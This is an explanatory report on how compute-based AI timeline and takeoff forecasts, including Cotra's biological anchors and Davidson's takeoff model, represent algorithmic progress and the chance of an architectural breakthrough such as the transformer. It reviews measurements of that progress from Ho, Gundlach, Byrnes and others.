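# How AI timeline and takeoff models represent the chance of an architectural breakthrough

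## What these forecasts calculate, and what would count as an architectural breakthrough

Forecasters of advanced AI estimate when AI systems will reach a given level of ability, such as the ability to do AI research, and how fast the systems will improve once they are near that level. Some forecasters poll experts or weigh arguments. Others project the quantities that go into building an AI system and calculate a date from them. The best-known of these calculations combine growth in computing power with a term for better methods.

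Modern AI systems are neural networks. A network's architecture is how its parts connect and what they compute. Most leading language models use one architecture, the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Another architecture of equal importance might arrive next year, in twenty years, or never. Forecasters differ in whether and where they include that possibility in their calculations.

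### Effective compute

Training a network means repeatedly adjusting its numerical settings until its output fits a body of data. A system's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). In 2023 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, put the largest training run to date at around 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the numbers are large, forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A thousandfold increase is 3 OOMs, a doubling is about 0.30, and 2.4 OOMs is a factor of about 250.

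More compute can make a system more capable, and so can a better method, which gets the same result from less compute. Forecasters call this improvement in methods algorithmic progress. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured it by finding the least compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 that amount was 44 times smaller. This factor of 44 is a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which compute would have to grow under the old method to match the new method's results.

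Multiplying the two sources of improvement gives effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency here is measured relative to a fixed reference method, which has an efficiency of 1. Compute in the largest AI experiments grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Hernandez and Brown estimate that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold over the same period, which implies a 25-fold gain from algorithms. These gains add when expressed in OOMs, so 5.5 from compute plus 1.4 from algorithms gives 6.9 for effective compute.

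Estimates of "algorithmic" progress often include gains from better training data as well as better network designs, so they don't measure architectural improvement alone. On a simple reading of the experiment in Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data*, data accounts for most of the progress between 2019 and 2024.

### From a gap to a date

A forecast of this type takes a current level of effective compute, a growth rate, and a threshold at which the capability in question should appear, and calculates when effective compute will cross that threshold. Epoch AI's 2023 interactive forecast is a simple example. For each future year, it multiplies the money available for a training run, the FLOP that a dollar buys, and the accumulated gain from algorithms. It predicts that the capability will arrive in the first year when the product exceeds the threshold.

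Setting the threshold takes a lot of judgement. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, lists two key uncertainties behind such dates: how to measure algorithmic progress, and how the share of real tasks that AI can automate relates to effective compute.

Suppose that the threshold lies 6 OOMs above today's effective compute, a factor of a million. Suppose also that training compute grows 4× a year (0.60 OOM) and that algorithms become 3× more efficient each year (0.48 OOM). Effective compute then grows 12× a year, or 1.08 OOMs, and the wait is

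6 ÷ (0.60 + 0.48) ≈ 5.6 years.

These figures are illustrative. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates an algorithmic rate close to this one from past language models, but the 6 OOMs are only a round number, and the 5.6 years is not a prediction.

Over those 5.6 years, compute supplies about 3.35 of the 6 OOMs and algorithms supply the other 2.65, a gain of roughly 450×. Much of that algorithmic gain would have to come from methods that do not exist yet, which could be many small refinements or mostly one new architecture. The forecast date is the same in either case, as long as the full gain arrives by then, so readers can't tell from the date alone which one the forecaster had in mind.

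The calculation above is a timeline model, which gives a date, or more often a probability distribution over dates, for a stated capability. A takeoff model estimates how long AI takes to get from one high level of capability to a much higher one. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to when it could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess is that this requires 4 OOMs more effective compute. In a simplified version of the model, where AI does not speed up its own development, effective compute grows by an average of 0.5 OOM a year, so takeoff lasts 8 years. The full simulation, where AI does speed up its own development, has a median of about 3 years. Some models estimate both timelines and takeoff. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures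 Model* (2025) uses one set of equations to estimate when AI can do all of a leading developer's coding work and how long it then takes to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

A new architecture's effect on the two kinds of answer depends on when it arrives. If it arrives before the lower milestone, it brings both milestones closer and may leave the interval between them unchanged. If it arrives between them, it shortens the interval. In Davidson's toy version, a sudden gain of 2 OOMs partway across the gap would shorten the interval from 8 years to 4.

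### What a new architecture could change

Two networks can be the same size, train on the same text with the same compute, and still differ in how information moves through them, as recurrent networks and transformers do. Before 2017, strong language models were usually recurrent networks, especially long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM reads a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size, so anything it needs from an earlier sentence has to stay in that memory through every step in between. A transformer keeps the earlier tokens available and uses an operation called attention to let each position draw directly on any of them. It can also process all the positions of a training text at once, which suits the parallel chips that train large models.

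Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each architecture's results, showing how the loss, a measure of error in predicting the next token, falls as compute grows. After subtracting the part of the loss that no model could remove, they found that the remaining loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for transformers. At those rates, halving the remaining loss takes about 31,000 times more compute with an LSTM and about 1,700 times more with a transformer. Removing four refinements that researchers had made to the transformer since 2017 changed its exponent only to −0.089. All the networks had fewer than 30 million parameters (adjustable settings), so the exponents are more reliable for networks of that size than for the largest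 systems. The results suggest reserving the term "architectural breakthrough" for changes on the scale of the move from LSTM to transformer, which ordinary improvements to an existing design fall well short of.

A breakthrough of that size could take the form of a level shift, a slope change or a gate.

A level shift is a one-off multiplier on effective compute. If a new design does with 10²⁴ FLOP what the old one did with 10²⁵, and the same tenfold advantage holds at every larger size, effective compute jumps one order of magnitude closer to the threshold and then grows at the old pace. In its newsletter, Epoch AI draws this on a graph of capability against compute as a line that moves sideways and stays parallel to the original.

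A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of return, either to compute or to time. The move from the LSTM to the transformer changed the return to compute. The two exponents imply that each OOM of compute put into a transformer is worth about 1.39 OOMs put into an LSTM (0.093 ÷ 0.067), so the transformer's advantage widens as training runs grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates the contrast with an algorithm worth 2× at 10¹⁵ FLOP, which may still be worth 2× at 10²⁵ or may by then be worth 1,000×. A test at the smaller size alone cannot show which. The return to time would change if, for instance, a new line of research raised algorithmic progress from 3× to 6× a year and kept it there.

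A gate is an ability that the old method could not reach with any feasible amount of compute. Suppose that an old design's error rate on some task falls towards 20% as compute grows but never goes below it, while a new design reaches 10% with 10²⁴ FLOP. The compute-equivalent gain at 10% error is the compute the old design would need to reach that error, divided by 10²⁴. The old design cannot reach 10% error with any amount of compute, so the gain has no finite value. In Gundlach and colleagues' formal definitions, the gain is undefined once an algorithm's performance has levelled off. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) raises a similar problem in image recognition, where early models "might need arbitrary amounts of compute" to match the best later ones.

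The table gives the compute-equivalent gain from the new method for training runs of three sizes. The slope change starts from the same tenfold gain as the level shift and then follows the 1.39 ratio.

| Form of breakthrough | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift | 10× | 10× | 10× |
| Slope change | 10× | about 60× | about 360× |
| Gate | no finite value | no finite value | no finite value |

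In practice, a steep enough slope change is hard to tell from a gate. If the old method would need 10⁶⁰ FLOP, it is useless even though the new method's gain over it is finite.

The effective-compute identity has trouble representing a gate, meaning a breakthrough that human-level AI requires no matter how much compute is available, because the identity needs a figure for how much compute with old methods would match a given amount with new ones. Davidson treats all algorithmic progress as more effective compute per unit of physical compute, and assumes that some amount of compute, however large, would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020. A critic who thinks the methods of 2020 lacked something essential rejects that assumption, and no growth rate for algorithms can express the disagreement. Hernandez and Brown discuss new capabilities separately from gains in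 efficiency, and they judge that new capabilities are probably the larger part of progress.

### An uncertain rate is not a chance of a jump

The 5.6-year example used a single, known rate of algorithmic progress, but real forecasters do not know the rate, and they can be unsure about it in different ways that are easy to confuse.

A forecaster may believe that algorithms improve at a constant rate without knowing what the rate is. Suppose the estimate is 0.48 OOM a year, give or take 0.15. If the true rate is 0.15 OOM higher, algorithms will be 0.15 OOM ahead of the estimate after one year and 0.9 OOM ahead after six. Alternatively, the forecaster may know the average rate but expect individual years to vary around it, in which case good and bad years partly cancel. If the yearly variation is 0.15 OOM and independent from one year to the next, the typical deviation after six years is only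 about 0.37 OOM (0.15 × √6). Noise can also apply to individual models instead of years. The regression that Erdil and Besiroglu fitted has a steady yearly trend, and its noise term represents how far each image classifier lands above or below the line.

Rare jumps add nothing in most years, and then several years' worth of progress at once. To represent them, a forecaster needs a distribution of jump sizes and a breakthrough rate, which is the probability per year that a breakthrough of a stated kind occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. At a breakthrough rate of 5% a year, about 74% of six-year periods would contain no breakthrough.

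A wide distribution over a constant rate does not reproduce this pattern, although it also spreads out the arrival dates. Epoch AI's interactive forecast, for example, runs its model many times. Each run draws one yearly rate of algorithmic progress and one ceiling on the total gain, and both stay fixed. Within a run, algorithms improve along a smooth curve that flattens as it nears the ceiling. A run that is 2 OOMs ahead of the typical one after six years gained roughly a third of an OOM on it every year. No run has algorithms that improve slowly for five years and then gain 2 OOMs in the sixth.

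The same evidence should also affect the two beliefs differently. After five years of slow progress, a forecaster who had allowed for a fast constant rate should think it much less likely and expect a later arrival, but a 5% yearly chance of a jump would remain plausible, since most five-year periods would pass without one. Two forecasters could publish the same curve of arrival dates today and, after five slow years, disagree sharply about whether a sudden arrival was still possible. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project raises this choice in notes on the group's model, which extrapolates a trend in AI capability. One option he describes is to give new paradigms some probability each year of changing the slope of the trend.

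## How algorithmic progress is measured, and how the transformer is averaged into it

To choose between a steady rate and rare jumps, a forecaster would look at how algorithms improved in the past. Researchers cannot observe that improvement directly, so they infer it from records of past models. They usually report one number, the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year. Recent reviews still rely on such a number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2–6× a year, citing a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies annual growth in compute per dollar (1.5×), growth in spending (2.5×) and a smooth gain from algorithms to get about 10× a year for effective compute, which implies roughly 2.7× for the algorithms.

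### From a list of models to a yearly rate

Ho and colleagues produced the estimate that most later work starts from. They collected test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, and for each one recorded its loss L, its publication date, its number of parameters N and the number of tokens it trained on, D. They began with a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from size and data:

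L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that no model can remove. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, and α and β set how fast. To let methods improve over time, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective quantities:

effective N = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

effective D = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are constant rates of improvement. The formula treats a model from 2020 as if it had more parameters and was trained on more text than an otherwise identical model from 2015. The fitting procedure searches for the constants that bring the predicted losses closest to the real ones.

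Effective parameters double every (ln 2)/a years and effective data every (ln 2)/b years. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two growth rates add. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8. The estimated doubling time for effective compute was 8.4 months, or growth of about 2.7× a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000×, though later accounts sometimes attach this figure to 2012–2023. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and point out that their data do not directly show a gain of even 10,000×.

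Progress is smooth in this formula because a and b are each constant over the whole period. The formula distinguishes good methods from poor ones only by publication date, so an LSTM and a transformer from the same month, with the same N and D, get the same predicted loss. If a new architecture brought a thousandfold gain in one year of a decade and nothing improved in the other nine, the average gain would be about 2× a year, even though no single year had that gain.

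Ho and colleagues tested for a jump by letting the rate of progress differ before and after a cutoff year. With the cutoff at the start of 2017, the year of the transformer, they found markedly faster progress afterwards. Other cutoffs made little difference, and the test has too little statistical power to be conclusive. They also tried versions in which α and β change over time, as they might if a new architecture changed the return to compute. These predicted held-out models about as well as the constant-rate version, so this historical record isn't enough to distinguish a steady multiplier from a changing slope.

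Another version of the formula lowers the predicted loss of every transformer by the same percentage. By this measure, the transformer was worth 7.2× more compute (interval 3.3× to 45.7×). In orders of magnitude, that is about a fifth of the 22,000×, or nearly two years of average progress. The extra term can represent a level shift but hardly a slope change, since the gain is 6.6× for a run of 10²² FLOP and 7.2× for one of 10²⁵ FLOP.

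Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that tying the quality of algorithms to the date assumes all developers have equally good methods at any moment. But developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If those with better methods use less data, the regression underestimates the value of data and attributes too much progress to the passage of time. Controlled experiments put β near 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04, a difference they attribute to the scale of the models in their dataset. Whitfill's initial estimate is that the growth rate could be overstated about ninefold, which would reduce 2.7× a year to roughly 1.1×. The bias could also run the other way, if the developers with the best methods also use the most data. Anson Ho, the study's lead author,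 called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's newsletter.

### Taking the gain apart by experiment

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000× by training models. They started with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. They altered a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. The largest single saving in compute, 1.87×, came from moving normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range, earlier in each layer. A better optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters during training) saved 1.67×, a newer way of encoding word order saved 1.44×, and a newer activation function saved 1.17×. Different schedules for the size of the training steps changed the result by less than 5%.

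These gains overlap. Undoing four of the refinements at once reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33, compared with the 3.55 expected if the separate gains multiplied. At this scale, a modern transformer was 7.9× more efficient than an LSTM, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7×. Even with generous published estimates for things they did not test, such as better data, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100× at small scale, which left 290× or more unexplained.

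Their explanation is that the largest gains grow with compute. The transformer's lead over the LSTM was 7.9× at one level of loss and 29× at a lower level that takes more compute to reach. Extending the two architectures' loss curves gives a lead of about 77× at 2017 compute levels, and the lead keeps widening after that.

They found one other gain of this kind, from a change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most extra compute for a larger model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model and data should grow in equal proportion, a correction named after their model, Chinchilla. The two rules give similar results in small training runs but diverge in large ones.

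The table shows how Gundlach and colleagues' estimates add up for a notable 2023 model, which they put at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The shares are in orders of magnitude (OOMs).

| Source of gain | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other refinements | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

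The total works out to 2.1× a year over 2012–2023. The total is smaller than 22,000× by a factor of about 6.5. Better data, missing innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the gap. The transformer's share is 72% here, compared with about 20% in Ho and colleagues' version, mainly because the experiments let its advantage grow with scale.

The 352× figure relies on extending the curves about five orders of magnitude beyond the data, because the LSTM runs stopped near 10¹⁷ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×, although the changes that depend on scale still made up most of it.

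The LSTM may also be a weak baseline. It had a single layer, and although a two-layer version did worse at the sizes tested, that is weak evidence about networks thousands of times larger. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The experiments provide stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for the size of the multiplier. The power-law fits are close, and Droppo and Elibol had already found in 2021 that transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs in acoustic models.

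### Growth that depends on the yardstick

When a new method's advantage over older ones grows with compute, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which old method is the reference. Suppose a developer adopts one transformer design and then changes only the size of its training runs, which grow 4.1× a year (0.61 OOM). Because the ratio between the two exponents is 1.39, the compute an LSTM would need to keep up grows by 0.61 × 1.39 ≈ 0.85 OOM a year. Measured against the LSTM, the 0.24 OOM difference counts as algorithmic progress of roughly 70% a year, even though the algorithm has not changed.

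Gundlach and colleagues measure the same series of modern transformers against two baselines, LSTMs and dense transformers. The series uses a mixture-of-experts design, which runs only part of the network for each token, whereas dense transformers run the whole network every time. The algorithms improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but their gain over dense transformers is a constant 2×, which is a growth rate of 0%.

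A regression could in principle separate the effect of better algorithms from that of bigger training runs, because its data include models of different sizes from the same year. But new methods and larger runs arrived together, and Ho and colleagues list this correlation as a limitation of their estimate.

A forecaster has to measure effective compute against the same reference used to set the threshold. If a forecaster says that a capability needs 6 OOMs more effective compute than today's best model, the reference is already a modern transformer. The 63% then can't be counted toward those 6 OOMs, because it measures how badly LSTMs would have done in the same training runs.

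Ho accepts much of this argument. In Epoch AI's newsletter, he concludes that almost all existing estimates were misleading, because better data and a few scale-dependent changes can look like a steady stream of new algorithms. But he doubts that scale dependence explains everything. The experiments span many orders of magnitude, and models had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which he thinks is easier to explain by better data than by scale dependence. His best guess is that software progress, including data and all stages of training, is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

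Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew historically, but only about every 13 months for training runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The transformer accounts for almost all of even that slower progress. Because progress depends on scale, algorithms would improve more slowly than the usual average implies if compute stopped growing and the future resembled the past.

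But scale dependence also weakens the reason to think the future will resemble the past. Larger training runs may bring new methods within reach, and those at 10³² FLOP could be more numerous or more powerful than those at 10²⁷. A breakthrough could also be larger if it comes later. In Forethought's example, an algorithm that gives a 3× gain today might give 100× if researchers found it later and used it in much larger runs. A larger gain would also be easier to notice. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a poor implementation might beat an LSTM by 100×. A model that samples the date and size of a breakthrough independently leaves out this connection between them.

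The note also questions whether the 2× gain from mixture-of-experts designs is constant. It cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, one estimating 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰. If the gain does grow with compute, progress relative to dense transformers is slower than progress relative to LSTMs but more than zero.

### What has improved since the transformer

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) identifies five kinds of improvement that a single average mixes together. One kind is changes to the core learning algorithm, such as its architecture and optimiser. Byrnes attributes to this kind the transformer plus probably less than another 10× improvement between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30% a year. He reaches that figure by allowing 2–3× for mixture-of-experts designs, under 1.5× for five smaller refinements, and perhaps 2× for tricks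 that Gundlach and colleagues left out.

Byrnes puts methods that make long inputs practical in a separate group, which he considers important but cannot quantify. Engineering for a particular chip or cluster can save a lot of compute, but the savings are limited because processor utilization cannot exceed 100%. Better data helps by an unknown amount. The remaining changes, such as training on human feedback and having models reason at length before answering, add abilities that an efficiency figure does not capture well.

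As a check, Byrnes compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a small model that matched it seven years later for $73. The cost halved about every 9 months, very near Ho and colleagues' figure for compute. Byrnes, who disclaims any expertise in training language models, offers a rough guess that the learning algorithm contributed only 5× of this 600-fold fall, with 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data and 2.5× from engineering.

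The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, removes some of the guesswork. Entrants race to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set loss on a set body of text, and the organisers record every winning method. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates that the compute needed for this kind of model fell by about 1.6× a year between 2019 and 2026. Small design changes contributed most. None of the winning methods clearly became more valuable with scale, and some probably work only at that size.

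The same article gives 1.58× a year for Gundlach and colleagues' own experiments at 10¹⁸ FLOP. This is close to the speedrun rate, but the match offers limited reassurance because the periods differ. The 1.58× averages a total gain of 155× over 2012–2023, which includes the transformer, while the speedrun period begins after it. For 2019–2023, the experiments account for only 2.85×, or about 1.3× a year, against 6.8× inferred from the speedrun. Forethought spreads the same 155× over 2017–2025, which gives about 1.9× a year. When most of a gain comes from one event, the annual rate depends heavily on the start and end dates chosen.

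Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tried to separate the gains from better models and better data in an experiment that Dwarkesh Podcast published in September 2026. They chose a public model recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Over the whole period, better data gave a 12.0× gain (1.51× a year) and better recipes gave 3.7× (1.24× a year). The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, both transformers, so the 1.24× rate comes from a period of refinement within one architecture.

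Upgrading both together gave a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, much less than the 44× from multiplying the separate gains. The result may not hold for the largest models. Patel and Han expect careful data filtering to matter less at that scale, and they think the main value of many model improvements was to make very large training runs possible. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP measures little of that value.

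Millidge (2025) argued earlier, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, that data drives most progress. Gundlach is more sceptical. He thinks much of the apparent gain from data since GPT-2 came from training on more text and repeating it less, and he estimates the gain from higher data quality alone at around 2–4×. Millidge also saw signs in 2025 that large developers were changing their architectures more than in 2022–2024, when they mainly scaled up.

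If one of those changes had greatly altered the return to compute, the effect might show up in the performance of released models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tests this on a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, comparing the benefit of extra training compute in later periods with the benefit in the year starting in late 2022. The estimated changes were all positive, but none was statistically significant. The baseline estimate is imprecise, so the test could have missed a moderate change in that benefit.

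### Faster estimates from catching up

Estimates from recent models can be far higher than any of these. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls once a model has reached it. For each of several scores on a combined benchmark, Scher fits a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. Across models from 2023 to 2025, the median of these lines shows compute falling 16× a year, and a weighted average shows about 60×. Scher expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

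One critic objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were the main cause of the result. When a developer uses far more compute than necessary to reach a score, the next competent model to reach it looks like a great algorithmic advance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band of scores as Grok 3 about a week later with much less compute, but algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. When Scher removed both inefficient models, the weighted average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim. The variation between scores is harder to dismiss. Estimates range from about 2× a year at one score to 30,000× at another, which suggests that a handful of models can produce almost any estimated rate.

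*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checked its main estimate with a similar direct comparison and also found a very wide range, which Epoch AI's newsletter gives as 2× to 400× a year, with a central value of 10×. The main method gave 6×. The dataset had too few starting models at different scales to test whether the gains depend on scale.

Catching up is also easier than leading. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the usual compute count leaves out the compute used to train the larger one. Later models may be better tuned to the tests, and many have been trained in step-by-step reasoning. A rate of 16× or 60× a year is therefore useful for predicting how soon others can copy a capability, but it is poor evidence of how fast the best methods extend the frontier and no evidence that a new architecture was responsible.

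### What a forecaster can take from the average

The historical rate of algorithmic progress already includes a large architectural jump. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms gained about 3.5 orders of magnitude between 2012 and 2023, 2.5 of which came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Without that switch, the gain is about 9.5×, or 1.23× a year. That annual rate is almost the same as Patel and Han's figure for model recipes since 2019, and not far from Byrnes's 30% a year, though Byrnes relied partly on Gundlach and colleagues.

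The rate of algorithmic progress since 2018 may not include any jump comparable to the transformer. The evidence comes mostly from published methods and small training runs, so it could miss a change that matters only at the frontier or that a company has kept secret. It also leaves out most of the gains from post-training.

The choice between these rates greatly affects forecast dates. In the earlier example, with 6 OOMs to go and algorithms improving 3× a year, the wait was 5.6 years. With only the 1.24× from model recipes it is about 8.6 years, and with the 1.57× from recipes and data together it is about 7.5. The same uncertainty affects models of takeoff. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that the rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty about whether AI research could accelerate itself without more compute, and that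 published estimates of the rate differ by an order of magnitude.

A forecaster who extends the full average into the future implicitly assumes that gains as large as the transformer's will keep coming, whether from a new architecture every decade or so, better data, or something else. A forecaster who uses the slower rate for model recipes assumes that no such architecture will arrive, unless the forecast includes a separate chance of one. Adding that chance on top of the 3× average would count the transformer twice, once in the ordinary trend and again as the precedent for the next breakthrough.

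## Models that wait for enough compute

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) forecasts when a developer could afford enough compute to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with as large an effect on the world as the industrial revolution. Most later compute-based models descend from this forecast. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, had to choose a rate of algorithmic progress when researchers had published very few measurements of it.

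### The biological anchors calculation

The calculation starts with a probability distribution over the training compute that transformative AI would need with 2020 methods. Cotra then forecast how much algorithmic progress would reduce that requirement and how much compute a developer could buy. The chance that compute is sufficient in a given year is the share of the adjusted distribution that lies below what a developer could buy that year.

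Nobody knew the requirement, so Cotra estimated it from biology in six ways, called anchors. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain does by age 32, about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra added about 3 OOMs because artificial systems learn less efficiently, and gave little or no weight to amounts developers could already afford. The resulting median was near 10²⁸ FLOP. The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. At about 10²⁵ FLOP per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

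Three more anchors assume a neural network that does somewhat more computation per second than the brain and needs data in the way existing networks do. They differ in horizon length, which is roughly how long the system must act before its trainers can tell whether a change made it better or worse. The central estimate is about 10³⁰ FLOP multiplied by the horizon in seconds, so a nine-hour horizon gives about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The genome anchor assumes as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and a long horizon.

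The table shows the probability that Cotra gave each anchor, its median requirement, how long better algorithms take to halve that requirement, and roughly how far they can reduce it by 2100.

| Anchor | Weight | Requirement with 2020 methods | Halving time | Ceiling on algorithmic gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ FLOP | 3.5 years | 2 OOMs |
| Short-horizon network | 20% | 10³¹ FLOP | 3 years | 2 OOMs |
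| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 3 years | 3 OOMs |
| Medium-horizon network | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 3 OOMs |
| Long-horizon network | 15% | 10³⁸ FLOP | 2 years | 4 OOMs |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 2 years | 5 OOMs |
| None of these | 10% | more than the evolution anchor | none given | none given |

The halving times correspond to algorithms becoming 1.2 to 1.4 times more efficient each year. Cotra set lower ceilings for the anchors that require less compute, reasoning that if a task already takes little compute, researchers have less room to reduce it. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes the passage.

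How much compute a developer can afford depends on its price and on how much the developer will spend. In Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the model, the price halves about every 2.5 years until it has fallen by 6 orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP.

The medium-horizon anchor shows how these parts combine. In 2020 a million dollars bought roughly 10²³ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ per dollar. By 2040 the price has halved eight times, and Cotra expected a developer to be willing to spend about $100 billion, which would buy 2.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Algorithms have halved the requirement ten times, from 3 × 10³⁴ to about 3 × 10³¹. The developer is still short by a factor of 12. Algorithms can't help any further, because ten halvings use up the 3 OOMs under the ceiling, so cheaper chips and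 larger budgets have to close the gap. At the same rates they do so in about 2044. (This treats the ceiling as a sudden stop, whereas Cotra's curves flatten gradually, and her growth in spending slows after 2040.)

Using the whole distribution instead of a single median gives about an 8% chance of enough compute by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about how much compute is required. In the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra put the range for that requirement at about 22 orders of magnitude and judged the uncertainty from outside the model to be considerable but smaller.

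### A halving time taken from image classifiers

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, which found that the required compute halved about every 16 months, a trend based on six models. She also noted their finding that commercial software for a type of optimisation problem had halved its solving time about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. A third source, Katja Grace's 2013 review of six fields, suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months, according to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who knew its results.

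She then lengthened these times to between 2 and 3.5 years. Researchers can work directly on reducing the compute needed to train an image classifier, but they could not measure progress on a transformative model because nobody had trained one. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. Cotra warned that the size of the adjustment was a matter of judgement and that some readers would reasonably shorten the times instead.

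The 16-month halving time measures improvement within one broad family of designs. AlexNet and EfficientNet, the first and last models in the series, are both convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. Hernandez and Brown found faster gains for some other systems, including transformers. Cotra's smooth rate therefore excludes much of the progress that later estimates include in their averages, and she lowered the rate further.

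### Where a breakthrough enters the model

Cotra distinguished steady, incremental progress from "breakthrough" progress, which takes the difficulty of training a transformative model from "astronomically large" or "impossible" to "broadly feasible". The halving times and ceilings represent incremental progress. Breakthrough progress belongs in the last row of the table, where no anchor provides enough compute and training a transformative model has to wait for a breakthrough.

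Cotra gave that row 10%. She thought 25% was defensible but did not see how anyone would defend 50% or more. One reason was that machine learning had already matched some abilities that animals evolved, such as recognising objects, with far less computation than evolution used. She estimated that training AlphaStar, a 2019 system that plays the game StarCraft II, took less computation than one second of evolution.

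To turn the requirement into dates, she assumed that in this 10% of cases nobody develops transformative AI before 2100. The model's probability of arrival by year Y is therefore

P(Y) = w₁P₁(Y) + w₂P₂(Y) + … + w₆P₆(Y) + 0.10 × 0

Each w is an anchor's weight, and each P(Y) is the chance that its requirement is affordable by then. The final zero represents a breakthrough of Cotra's second kind. She called the assumption somewhat conservative. It keeps the total from rising above 90%, whatever happens to spending or chip prices.

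Because of the zero, a forecaster who raises the last weight to reflect a belief that a breakthrough is necessary gets a lower chance of transformative AI. If the last weight rises from 10% to 25% and the others shrink in proportion, the chance by 2050 falls from 47% to 39%, and the chance by 2100 falls from 78% to 65%. A forecaster who expects current methods to fail can't use the weights to express a belief that someone will soon find better ones.

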